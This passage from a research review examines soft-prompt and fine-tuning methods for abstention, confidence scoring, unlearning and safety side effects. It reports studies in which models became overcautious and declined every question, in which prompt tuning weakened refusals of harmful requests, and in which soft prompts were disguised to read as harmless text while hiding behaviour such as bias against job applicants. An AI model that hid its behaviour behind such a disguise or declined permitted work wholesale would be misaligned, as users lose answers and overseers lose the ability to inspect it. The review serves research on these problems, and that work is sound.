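Most of the improvement in AUACC came from better answers. On CoQA, the answering prompt added about 15 points and the checking prompt only 1.4. Some of the answers may have scored higher only because their wording was closer to the reference, since the scoring program compared the two word by word. For instance, it counted "George H W Bush" as wrong because the reference answer was "George Bush". The checking prompt was trained on labels of the same kind, so it may partly predict whether an answer has the expected wording.

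On the two datasets that supply a passage, OPT-2.7B with the answering prompt was more accurate than OPT-30B without a soft prompt, a model eleven times its size. On TriviaQA, it remained about 10 points behind. One would expect this if a soft prompt draws out abilities a model already has but adds little knowledge.

Training the checking prompt greatly improved self-evaluation. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with the written words "The answer is", the probability of "correct" had an AUROC of only 51% on CoQA, barely better than chance, compared with 76% for the trained prompt. But on TriviaQA, the checking prompt alone (76%) predicted correctness less well than the answer's own probability (82%). Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone.

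ASPIRE needs a lot of labelled data. On CoQA, its AUROC was 67% with 1,000 training examples, lower than semantic entropy achieved on the bare model. It rose to 74% with 2,000 examples, 78% with 10,000 and 80% with 50,000. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 79% with 2,000 examples, only about a point higher than semantic entropy achieved on the bare model.

The main reason for caution is that Chen and colleagues adapted GPT-2 models from 2019 and OPT models from 2022, none larger than 2.7 billion parameters and none trained to follow instructions. Current models may already give better confidence scores, which would leave less for a checking prompt to improve.

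Mrykhin and Malykh's results suggest that trained vectors still help on newer models. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Probes with the vectors beat ordinary linear probes in eight of nine cases. On TriviaQA, the vectors raised AUROC from 76% to 86% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 87% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A version that read only the question, before the model had answered, also beat an ordinary probe that read both question and answer in eight of nine cases.

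### Fine-tuning a model to abstain

R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method that later studies often use as a baseline, teaches a model to abstain by changing its weights. The researchers first have the model answer a set of training questions, then fine-tune it to repeat its correct answers and to output "I don't know" for the questions it got wrong.

Each label depends on a single answer, which makes it unreliable. If a model would get a question right eight times out of ten but happens to miss it this time, training teaches it to decline. If it gets most of the training questions wrong, it is mostly trained to answer "I don't know". Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, observed this with Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model. After R-Tuning, about 60% of its answers were "I don't know", and they believe that later training could not reverse this. *Purging the Gray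 Zone* (2026) also warns that abstention fine-tuning can make a model decline too much or too little.

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, based the labels on the model's uncertainty instead, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers that all mean "Canberra" give 0, while five for Canberra, three for Sydney and two for Melbourne give 1.03. When the entropy was above a chosen threshold, they set the desired answer to "I don't know the answer".

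They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA and measured its distance from a perfect model that answers everything correctly. With I wrong and C right answers to D questions, the distance is:

√[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

| Test | Original model | R-Tuning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, familiar datasets | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.428 |
| Short answers, new datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.473 |
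| Full sentences, familiar datasets | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.364 |
| Full sentences, new datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.406 |

Semantic entropy did better than the original model in all four tests, while R-Tuning did worse in three. The gains from semantic entropy were modest. Tjandra and colleagues report "up to 30.1% reduction in hallucination rates", but this figure compares their distance measure with that of an R-Tuning variant that did especially badly. The distance in that test was only 4% lower than the original model's.

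### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning has a model try out answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than declining to answer. This may explain why *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline when they should, found that reasoning models answer more accurately but are worse at abstaining.

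*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know" only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and 91% when λ = 10.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on difficult mathematics problems. Without a penalty, it got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell by almost half, to 6.3%, while right answers fell only one point, to 87.6%. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.8%, but right answers fell to about 63%. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ = 20 declined every puzzle.

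Jha and colleagues saw a similar collapse on multiple-choice medical questions. They gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0.3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 65%. Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it attempted, so unless it could pick out the ones it was likely to get right, abstaining on everything had a higher expected reward. After training, it abstained on 100% of the questions.

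Under the same rewards, the stronger Qwen3 4B abstained on 41% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, and its right answers from 65% to 48%. Abstaining at the same rate at random would have left about 17% wrong and 41% right, so Qwen seems to have become somewhat selective about which questions it declines. However, the test had only about 100 questions.

Reinforcement learning also requires the model to abstain sometimes during training, so that abstention can be rewarded. Granite initially abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so "I don't know" hardly ever came up in training, and the trained model never abstained.

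### Does a model need to learn abstention?

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines why reinforcement learning of this kind reduces errors. At a fixed coverage, a method can leave fewer wrong answers either by correcting some or by withholding more. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and must decline to answer 30. If it withholds 25 wrong answers, 15 remain. If training also corrects 4 of those, 11 remain, even though the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

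An analysis of TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, found that its advantage came almost entirely from giving better answers. Of the questions the TruthRL-trained model declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. Applying a semantic entropy threshold to the original model selected questions to decline just as well, since the model had got 84.6% of them wrong.

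They therefore trained models only to answer correctly and used a threshold to decide when to abstain. The table shows the percentage of answers given that were wrong, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Each row compares the methods at the same coverage. The thresholds use a probe trained to predict whether an answer is right, and UCPO is another reinforcement learning method.

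| Method trained to abstain | Errors with that method | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than adding a threshold to the original model. TruthRL was nearly as good as the combined method on average, and better on one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B. But an operator can move a threshold at any time, while changing TruthRL's abstention reward requires retraining, and this moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. Mohamadi et al. and Jha et al. found that rewards had much larger effects on coverage, so the size of the effect may depend on the model and task.

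ASPIRE divides the work the same way, with one soft prompt to improve answers and another for the confidence score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call it the closest earlier method, but they did not run it. Chen and colleagues did not test LoRA or full fine-tuning, and Mrykhin and Malykh leave comparisons with other adaptation methods for future work. It is therefore unknown whether a checking prompt would beat a good probe on a current model, or how much accuracy an operator would lose by using an answering prompt instead of reinforcement learning.

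### What a soft prompt might act on

A soft prompt in front of the question could make a model abstain by strengthening signals the model already has. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their test questions either had an answer or were unanswerable, for example because a necessary document was missing.

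Just before the model starts its reply, the margin is the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer minus the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention. On one unanswerable question, Qwen3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the answer token was about 26 times as probable as the abstention token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

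The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward networks. About 5% of these components matter most. Those that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified the abstention components up to threefold. This reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models wrongly answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they wrongly declined from 32% to 42%. Amplification therefore mostly made the models more cautious in general. A small network trained on the components' separate contributions reduced wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13% and raised the AUROC from 78% to 86%, so the components contain information that the model's own decision does not fully use.

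A soft prompt could lower the margin equally on every question, which would leave the AUROC unchanged, or lower it more on questions that the model should decline. Researchers could find out which by measuring the margin with and without the soft prompt. Nguyen and colleagues did not study soft prompts or wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors that ASPIRE is designed to detect.

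Changing an internal signal of correctness does not necessarily make answers more correct. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Shifting the signal changed how strongly a model favoured its own answer, but not how accurate the model was.

### New kinds of question

Learned abstention carries over fairly well to similar questions. Tjandra and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept most of their improvement when tested on a different set of factual questions. Mohamadi and colleagues report that the trade-off their models learned on one set of medical exam questions also held on another. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network that improved decisions in all 24 comparisons on two new datasets, which also tested whether questions were answerable. The average improvement was 7 percentage points,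 compared with 12 on familiar datasets.

Transfer between very different tasks is much worse. Mrykhin and Malykh trained their vectors and probe for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third. The AUROC was 63% on trivia, 53% on medical questions and 52% on mathematics, where 50% is chance. On mathematics, an ordinary probe without trained vectors did better, at 57%. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that transfer is poor because the datasets differ too much in answer format and type of error.

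*Unsure but Certain* found the same limit with a probe trained on school mathematics. The probe was almost useless on science questions, although a new probe trained on those questions worked. The model still contained the information, but the old probe could not detect it.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested ASPIRE on each dataset separately, so their results don't show whether a checking prompt works on unfamiliar tasks. Anyone using one on a new kind of question should plan to collect labelled answers, retrain the prompt and choose a new threshold, because the same score may no longer correspond to the same chance of being right.

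## Do the model's other abilities and safeguards stay intact?

Removing a soft prompt restores the original model exactly, because training never changed the weights, but while the prompt is attached it can affect every answer, including those unrelated to its purpose. In most comparisons, soft prompts disturbed a model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. But in the broadest study of safeguards, prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to make chat models comply with more harmful requests, while two other lightweight methods, LoRA and IA³, usually did not.

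### Removing a soft prompt

To remove a soft prompt, the software stops putting its vectors in front of the input. Unmerged LoRA matrices are just as easy to remove. If the matrices have been merged, an engineer can subtract them from the weights, though rounding may leave tiny differences. Full fine-tuning overwrites the weights, so undoing it requires a saved copy of the original model.

When switching away from a soft prompt in the middle of a conversation, the software has to recompute the stored keys and values of the earlier text because they still reflect that prompt. The model's earlier replies also stay in the conversation and influence later ones.

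An operator can decide for each query whether to attach the soft prompt, for example by using a factuality prompt for factual questions and leaving it off for programming or translation. But the operator would need a reliable way to sort queries, and many requests don't fit one category. Writing a program, for instance, may require knowing a fact about a software library.

"Catastrophic forgetting" means that training on a new task destroys a model's older abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues say their KL penalty helps prevent it. Soft prompt tuning leaves the model's weights frozen, so here the term only describes how the model behaves while the prompt is attached.

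### The same task on new material

Lester and colleagues tested how well prompt tuning and full fine-tuning carried over to unfamiliar text. They trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia passages, and tested it on six other datasets without further training. The scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with the reference answers.

| Test data | Type of text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
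|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

Prompt tuning was ahead by 2 points on average across the six new datasets, but only because of TextbookQA. The two methods were practically level on the other five. The gap on TextbookQA is too large to be random variation in training, since repeated runs varied by only 3 or 4 points.

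In a second test, the model had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. After training on questions from the website Quora, the model correctly classified 76.3% of sentence pairs from news articles with prompt tuning, compared with 73.1% with full fine-tuning. When it was trained on the news pairs and tested on the Quora questions, the two methods were about equal.

Lester and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less able to memorise quirks of its training data, such as words that happen to correlate with the right answer. This would explain why prompt tuning did best on text that differed most from Wikipedia.

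Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation. They trained models to translate from English into German or Chinese, then tested them on other source languages, including French, Hindi, Turkish and Polish. Prompt tuning and LoRA generally transferred better than full fine-tuning, especially on large models. This was a fairly easy kind of transfer because the target language stayed the same.

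Both studies tested the trained task on new material, but neither tested whether a model with a question-answering prompt could still summarise an article or write a poem.

### Answers in the wrong language

A soft prompt can also learn unintended behaviour from its training data. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, to summarise English articles. They then tested the model on articles in other languages, where each summary was supposed to be in the language of the article. The model often wrote part of the summary in English.

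The problem was worse with full fine-tuning and in smaller models. An automatic language detector gave these figures for how often the summaries of Russian articles were in Russian:

| Model size | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| 13 billion parameters | 57.5% | 84.4% |

Prompt tuning preserved the model's Russian much better, but even the largest model still failed about one time in six. The original weights still contained the ability to write Russian, so removing the prompt would have restored it.

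The longer Vu and colleagues trained a soft prompt on English, the more English appeared in the model's summaries in other languages. Full fine-tuning caused this problem sooner. At the first saved version, after 5,000 of 100,000 steps, more than 60% of the characters in the fully fine-tuned model's Russian and Thai summaries came from the basic character set used for English.

Longer prompts had a similar drawback. On the largest model, going from 1 vector to 10 improved Thai summaries by 4.8 points, even though less of the output was in Thai. Going from 10 to 100 reduced both the quality and the share of output in Thai. The extra vectors helped the model learn to summarise, but also to write its summaries in English.

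These results may be optimistic because Vu and colleagues picked, for each language, the saved version that did best on 250 examples in that language. Someone with only English data would not know when to stop training.

They also found that making 1% of the training data unlabelled text in other languages, with gaps for the model to fill in, greatly reduced the unwanted English where the problem was severe. This remedy works only for side effects that someone has anticipated.

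### Prefixes that store a document

Researchers have also measured general knowledge with a trained prefix attached. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes to store long documents, such as medical records or a grammar book, so a model could answer questions about them without rereading the text. These prefixes are far larger than an ordinary soft prompt, with up to 8,192 positions in every layer.

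The researchers first trained the prefix to predict each next token of the document. The prefix memorised the text almost perfectly and took up 107 times less memory than the document's own keys and values. But no training example had rewarded answering a question, and the model did poorly on questions that required it to combine or reason about the information.

They therefore replaced the training data and the loss:

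1. A program selects a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document.
2. The model reads the passage and writes a question or request about it. One of five kinds of general instruction, such as to ask for a summary or something creative, keeps these varied.
3. The model answers its own question with the passage still in view.
4. Training adjusts the prefix until the model's next-token probabilities without the passage match its probabilities with the passage.

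Step 4 minimises a KL divergence to imitate the model with the passage, whereas the usual KL penalty keeps the model close to its behaviour without the prompt.

To check for side effects, Eyuboglu and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects unrelated to the stored documents. They compared prefixes with LoRA matrices that used about as much memory. The MMLU score was 54.7% with the smallest prefix and 54.3% with one close to the largest, but it fell to 45.3% with the largest LoRA matrices.

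LoRA's decline starts at 54.7% in the paper's main text but at 60.0% in its appendix. If the appendix is right, the smaller LoRA matrices preserved general knowledge better than any of the prefixes. Even the smallest LoRA matrices had a rank of about 230, judging by their memory use, and the largest had a rank of 1,632, while common settings are between 4 and 64. The comparison therefore shows that a prefix can grow to store a lot of text with little further loss of general knowledge, but it is weak evidence against LoRA at normal sizes.

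Eyuboglu and colleagues don't know why prefixes held up better, but they found that training a prefix's first position can be harmful. Language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first position of any text, whatever it contains, and changing that position's keys and values made training unstable. In some runs, the MMLU score temporarily fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They avoided this by leaving the first position untrained. An ordinary soft prompt usually occupies the first position too, so it might also interfere with this attention pattern, but they did not test this.

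### Harmful requests and unfair assumptions

Taraghi and colleagues examined whether training on harmless data weakens a model's safeguards. They trained four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and first-generation Gemma) on two public collections of ordinary conversations. They compared prompt tuning, P-tuning, LoRA and IA³, which trains vectors that scale some of the values inside each layer.

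They trained 264 variants and excluded 29 that crashed or could no longer hold a sensible conversation. To measure safety, they gave the remaining 235 variants 330 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, malware and child abuse. The safety score is the percentage of replies that LLaMA Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, classified as safe.

Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points across all variants, a drop that could be due to chance. The differences between methods were clearer. Taraghi and colleagues report effect sizes that appear to measure how consistently paired results point in the same direction, not how many points the score changed. A value near 1 would mean that almost all the pairs point the same way.

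- Compared with the original models, prompt tuning (0.73) and P-tuning (0.72) reduced safety, while IA³ improved it (0.64).
- IA³ was safer than prompt tuning (0.94) and P-tuning (0.96).
- LoRA was safer than P-tuning (0.79), but its advantage over prompt tuning was not statistically significant.

According to the paper's summary, LoRA and IA³ both improved safety by a statistically significant amount, but the p-value for LoRA's gain was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

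A smaller set of runs with identical training settings gives a better idea of how large the changes are. The table shows the average change in percentage points across the four models. The last two columns come from a test of social bias.

| Method | Size | Safety | Correct when information is missing | Correct when information is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA³ | Standard | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
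| LoRA | Rank 4 | +4.9 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| | Rank 16 | +7.1 | −6.0 | −8.1 |
| Prompt tuning | 20 vectors | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 |
| | 50 vectors | −8.2 | −26.7 | −13.5 |
| | 100 vectors | −13.2 | −32.8 | −24.3 |
| P-tuning | 20 vectors | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
| | 50 vectors | +2.3 | −24.0 | −19.3 |
| | 100 vectors | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 |

Prompt tuning with 20 vectors led to unsafe replies to about 21 more of the 330 harmful requests. Longer prompts led to more unsafe replies on average, but the differences between lengths are uncertain because they come from only four models.

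Taraghi and colleagues conclude that settings such as the number of vectors do not overturn the general pattern, but P-tuning's large loss of safety became a small gain when they used more vectors. This gain may not be a real improvement, because a confused or irrelevant reply to a harmful request counts as safe, and accuracy on the bias test stayed low.

The bias test is especially relevant to abstention. One question describes a boy and a girl who talk to their teacher after a maths lesson, and asks which of them is bad at maths. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "Unknown". A second version of the text gives the answer. After prompt tuning on ordinary conversations, the models chose "Unknown" less often when it was correct. So a soft prompt can weaken a model's ability to recognise missing information as well as strengthen it.

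Prompt tuning reduced accuracy on both versions of the questions. LoRA also significantly reduced accuracy on the version with missing information, while IA³ had no significant effect on either version. None of the methods consistently reduced how strongly the models' answers followed stereotypes.

### Differences between models and tasks

The same training affected the four models' safety very differently. Llama 3's safety barely changed on average, and Qwen's rose slightly. Mistral's varied most. It started with the lowest score, 55%, and according to its documentation, it has no built-in moderation mechanism.

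Gemma began at 92% but was the only model with a statistically significant loss of safety. Its effect size was 1.04, the value expected if all 16 combinations of method and training settings had made it less safe. Taraghi and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that the parts of Gemma most important for safety are in its first and last layers, which may make them easier to disturb. The Gemma they tested was a 2024 model, so the result may not apply to the Gemma 3 model that Siddiqui and colleagues used.

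Taraghi and colleagues also trained 96 variants on programming exercises. Safety again fell significantly compared with the original models, and so did accuracy on bias questions with missing information. The loss of safety did not differ significantly from that in matching runs on conversations. This suggests that the problem is not specific to conversational training, though they tested only one programming dataset.

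Results from a second judge, GPT-4.1, supported the ranking of the methods. It classified 28.5% of the replies as unsafe after prompt tuning and 32.5% after P-tuning, compared with 15.8% after LoRA and 21.1% after IA³. Its classifications matched those of LLaMA Guard 2 on 86% to 93% of replies, depending on the method.

It is less clear whether soft prompts are inherently worse for safety. Taraghi and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.001 for every method, far below the rate that Lester and colleagues chose for prompt tuning. They also kept the PEFT library's default settings, which start an ordinary soft prompt from random numbers. At such low learning rates, the prompt may stay close to random noise. Prompt tuning and P-tuning also lowered the general quality of the models' conversations, which fits this explanation. The study is good evidence that soft prompts with common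 settings can weaken safeguards, but well-trained prompts might do less harm.

### Suppressing one subject and keeping the rest

Unlearning is a closer parallel to abstention, because it aims to stop a model from answering certain questions while it still answers others. In *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Bhaila, Van and Wu (2025) trained soft prompts to do this on Llama 2 7B. They first fine-tuned the model on all the data so that it had something to unlearn.

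The loss has three parts. The first uses a word such as "unknown" or "neutral" as the desired output for questions the model should no longer answer. The other two, the cross-entropy of the right answer and a KL penalty, apply to questions it should still answer. The table shows accuracy on new questions before and after attaching the soft prompt.

| Data | Accuracy on what to suppress | Accuracy on what to keep |
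|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 96.1% → 16.1% | 95.6% → 94.9% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 98.8% → 60.2% | 98.4% → 89.6% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 62.7% → 3.2% | 91.8% → 89.7% |

In the third row, the suppressed questions concern dangerous biological knowledge and the others concern general science. With the soft prompt, the model distinguished the two well. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so 3.2% on the suppressed questions means the model had mostly stopped choosing any option.

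The boundary between what to remove and what to keep was less clear for the Yelp reviews, which Bhaila and colleagues had grouped by similarity. There the soft prompt removed less of the intended material and affected more of the rest. Based on an estimate from their reported accuracy and F1 scores, about 8% of the reviews the model should still have classified received neither "positive" nor "negative". An abstention prompt could likewise make the model decline questions that only resemble ones it can't answer.

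The model scored 62.0% with the soft prompt and 61.7% without it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that was not part of the training data. It scored only 29.2% after full fine-tuning with the method that suppressed the dangerous knowledge most completely. The soft prompt's result is encouraging, but ARC-Challenge closely resembles the general science questions on which the soft prompt was trained to preserve performance. All of these results come from single training runs.

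This method leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, unlike unlearning that changes the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the soft prompt and get the original answers. The method is therefore useful only when the operator controls the server and attaches the prompt to every query.

### What a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty directly protects only the behaviour it measures. Siddiqui and colleagues calculate it only on the answers to their factual training questions, so their loss does not increase if the soft prompt changes how the model writes code or replies to a harmful request.

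Suppose, as a simplified example, that a chat model refuses a harmful request with a probability of 0.99 and complies with a probability of 0.01. A soft prompt then raises the probability of complying to 0.5. The KL divergence for this request is:

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.61

This is nearly eight times the penalty of 0.21 for shifting the answer about Australia's capital from "Sydney" to "Canberra" in the earlier example. A KL penalty would therefore strongly discourage the change, but only if the training data included such requests. If the data contained only trivia questions, the change would incur no penalty.

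A few harmful requests would not be enough, because the penalty is an average. If one training example in a thousand were a request like this, losing the safeguard would add only 0.0016 to the average penalty. A small improvement on the other 999 examples could outweigh that.

The penalty also covers only the answer tokens in the training data. A short factual answer may have just a few tokens, and each is predicted from the correct earlier tokens, whereas in actual use the model continues from its own output. The penalty doesn't directly measure how the model behaves several hundred tokens into a program or an essay.

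A heavier KL penalty does not always help, even on the examples it covers. Bhaila and colleagues tried several penalty weights on film reviews. With the weight on right answers set to 1, accuracy on the reviews to keep was 94.2% without a KL penalty, 94.9% with a KL weight of 0.5 and 93.1% with a KL weight of 1. With the weight on right answers reduced to 0.1, accuracy was 89.5%, 93.0% and 84.6%, respectively. The decline at the highest KL weight is hard to explain and may be due to chance, since they trained each version only once.

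Extending the KL penalty to more abilities and safeguards is fairly easy, because it doesn't need correct answers. The original model's own outputs can serve as the reference for programming tasks, conversations in several languages and harmful requests that it refuses. Jones and colleagues used reference prompts in this way for SynTra, but theirs were all questions about short passages. A broader set would protect more, although training would still have to balance the penalty against the rest of the loss.

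### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. Lester et al., Vu et al. and Zhang et al. mostly compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning, whereas Taraghi et al. compared them with the original models and did not test full fine-tuning. A soft prompt can harm a model's other abilities even if it harms them less than full fine-tuning does. For example, Vu et al.'s largest model wrote in Russian more often with prompt tuning than with full fine-tuning, but it did not always do so.

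The studies also measured different abilities. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, which remains in the frozen weights, and the model only has to pick an option. A refusal may depend on the first few words of a reply, so a modest change in probabilities can turn it into compliance. A soft prompt could plausibly leave an MMLU score almost unchanged while weakening refusals, but none of these studies measured both with the same prompt.

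The training goal and data also matter. Training a prompt only on English summaries doesn't penalise it for damaging the model's Russian, while the prefixes in *Cartridges* were trained on varied questions to imitate the model's own answers. Taraghi and colleagues also used varied conversations, so varied data isn't enough to preserve other abilities. Their training rewarded replies written by other models, which may have moved the four models further from their usual behaviour.

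Another difference is that Eyuboglu and colleagues started training from the keys and values of real text. When they started from random numbers, accuracy on questions about medical records fell from 55.3% to 29.9%. They did not report how this affected MMLU, but a prompt that works badly on its own task may well interfere with others.

The vectors' position also matters, because vectors placed after a text, like ASPIRE's checking prompt, can't affect how the model processes that text. *SLQ* (Lou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 20 trained vectors after an image or text and used the model's output at those positions to search for matching items.

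The base model can matter as much as the method. Larger models deteriorated less in experiments by Vu and colleagues, and models of similar size responded very differently in experiments by Taraghi and colleagues. Test results for one model therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

### Untested abilities

Siddiqui, Chen and Jones and their colleagues tested factuality and abstention prompts only on question answering, meeting summaries and clinical reports. None of them tested whether a model with the prompt attached could still program, hold long conversations, use tools, work in other languages or refuse harmful requests.

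Siddiqui and colleagues mention malware detection and digital forensics as areas where reliability matters. Models used for such work may have to read code, run programs and keep track of a long investigation. Good results on single trivia questions are weak evidence of whether the soft prompt would help or hinder that work.

Each of these abilities could suffer in its own way:

- **Programming:** A prompt trained on short answers might make a model stop too early or leave out necessary code. It might also make the model decline a task that it could solve by trying and testing.
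- **Long conversations:** As the text grows, the soft prompt may receive a smaller share of the model's attention, so its benefits and side effects could both fade. It might also make the model say "I don't know" about something the user mentioned earlier.
- **Tool use:** A model with a search tool should look up a fact it doesn't know. A prompt that rewards immediate abstention could lead it to give up instead. Tools also require commands in an exact format, which even a small change in probabilities can break.
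- **Other languages:** After training on English questions and English abstentions, a model might answer a French question in English or abstain less reliably in French.

Refusals need a separate test because the pretrained models that Siddiqui and colleagues used had few safeguards to lose. Even a perfect safety result on them would not show whether a chat model keeps its safeguards after soft prompt tuning.

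Most of these tests would be easy to run, because benchmarks already exist for all of these abilities and researchers only need to run the model on them with and without the soft prompt. They should report the results for each ability separately, since an average could hide a serious loss in one. They would also need to test several trained prompts, because two prompts with the same accuracy on factual questions could have quite different side effects.

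## Can anyone tell what a soft prompt does, and does it carry over to another model?

No existing method reliably shows what a soft prompt does. The words closest to its vectors can describe a different task. A translation model from 2026 can often describe the task, but not how the prompt changes the model's behaviour. Soft prompts also lose most or all of their benefit when moved unchanged to another model, so they often need retraining after a model update.

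### Looking up the nearest words

Each vector in a soft prompt has as many numbers as a token's embedding, so we can try to interpret it by looking up the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Lester and colleagues did this in 2021 with prompts for T5, using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The five tokens nearest to a vector often had related meanings, as with "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors did not produce such groups.

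Some of the neighbours also fitted the task. Prompts for BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" as neighbours, and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. The names of the answer categories also appeared among the neighbours, even when training had not started from them. But the neighbours did not form an instruction when read in order.

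Every vector has a nearest token, even if that token is far away. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and they warn that comparing the two directly may be misleading. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a vector could point in nearly the same direction as the vector for "science" but be so much longer that it lies far from every real word.

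The text tokens nearest to a soft prompt's vectors may also reflect the starting values more than the training. In the object-detection experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, every vector started as the embedding of a space character. After training, the nearest tokens were still close to that starting point, although the prompts had improved detection.

### Prompts that read as something else

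Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading this kind of reading can be. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and rating film reviews. They also chose 62 unrelated texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences, and added a term to the loss that kept the vectors close to the embeddings of one of these texts:

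L = CE + γ · (squared distance from the text's embeddings) / (number of vectors)

With γ at 0.01, the nearest tokens reproduced the unrelated text almost word for word on most tasks. The disguise reduced accuracy by only 0.6% to 2.3% of its original value, depending on the task. One prompt sorted news articles with 89% accuracy, but its nearest tokens read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as an undisguised prompt but read as a line of computer code.

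Prompts that read as a correct description of their task did no better, losing 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for the unrelated texts.

Khashabi and colleagues offer two reasons for this. First, each token is the nearest one for a region of vectors, so training can move a vector within that region without changing which token it reads as. Second, a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. Consistent with the second reason, making the prompt read as a chosen text lowered accuracy by 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 model but only 0.2% on the largest.

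These prompts were designed to mislead, whereas ordinary training has no term that favours a false reading. The neighbours of an ordinary soft prompt may therefore still contain useful hints, as they did for BoolQ, but they can't serve as a safety check. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers a harmless reading of it, while the prompt disadvantages a minority group.

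### Translating vectors into sentences

A trained translator may do better than a word lookup. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, built one for soft prompts trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. They took 539 tasks from a public collection in which each task comes with written instructions, and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each.
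2. They fed these vectors into a copy of the same model and used LoRA to train it to output the matching instructions. Ten paraphrases of each instruction provided extra training data.
3. For each of 96 new tasks, the translator generated ten descriptions from the task's soft prompt. The researchers used each description as a written prompt, kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples, and tested it on new examples.

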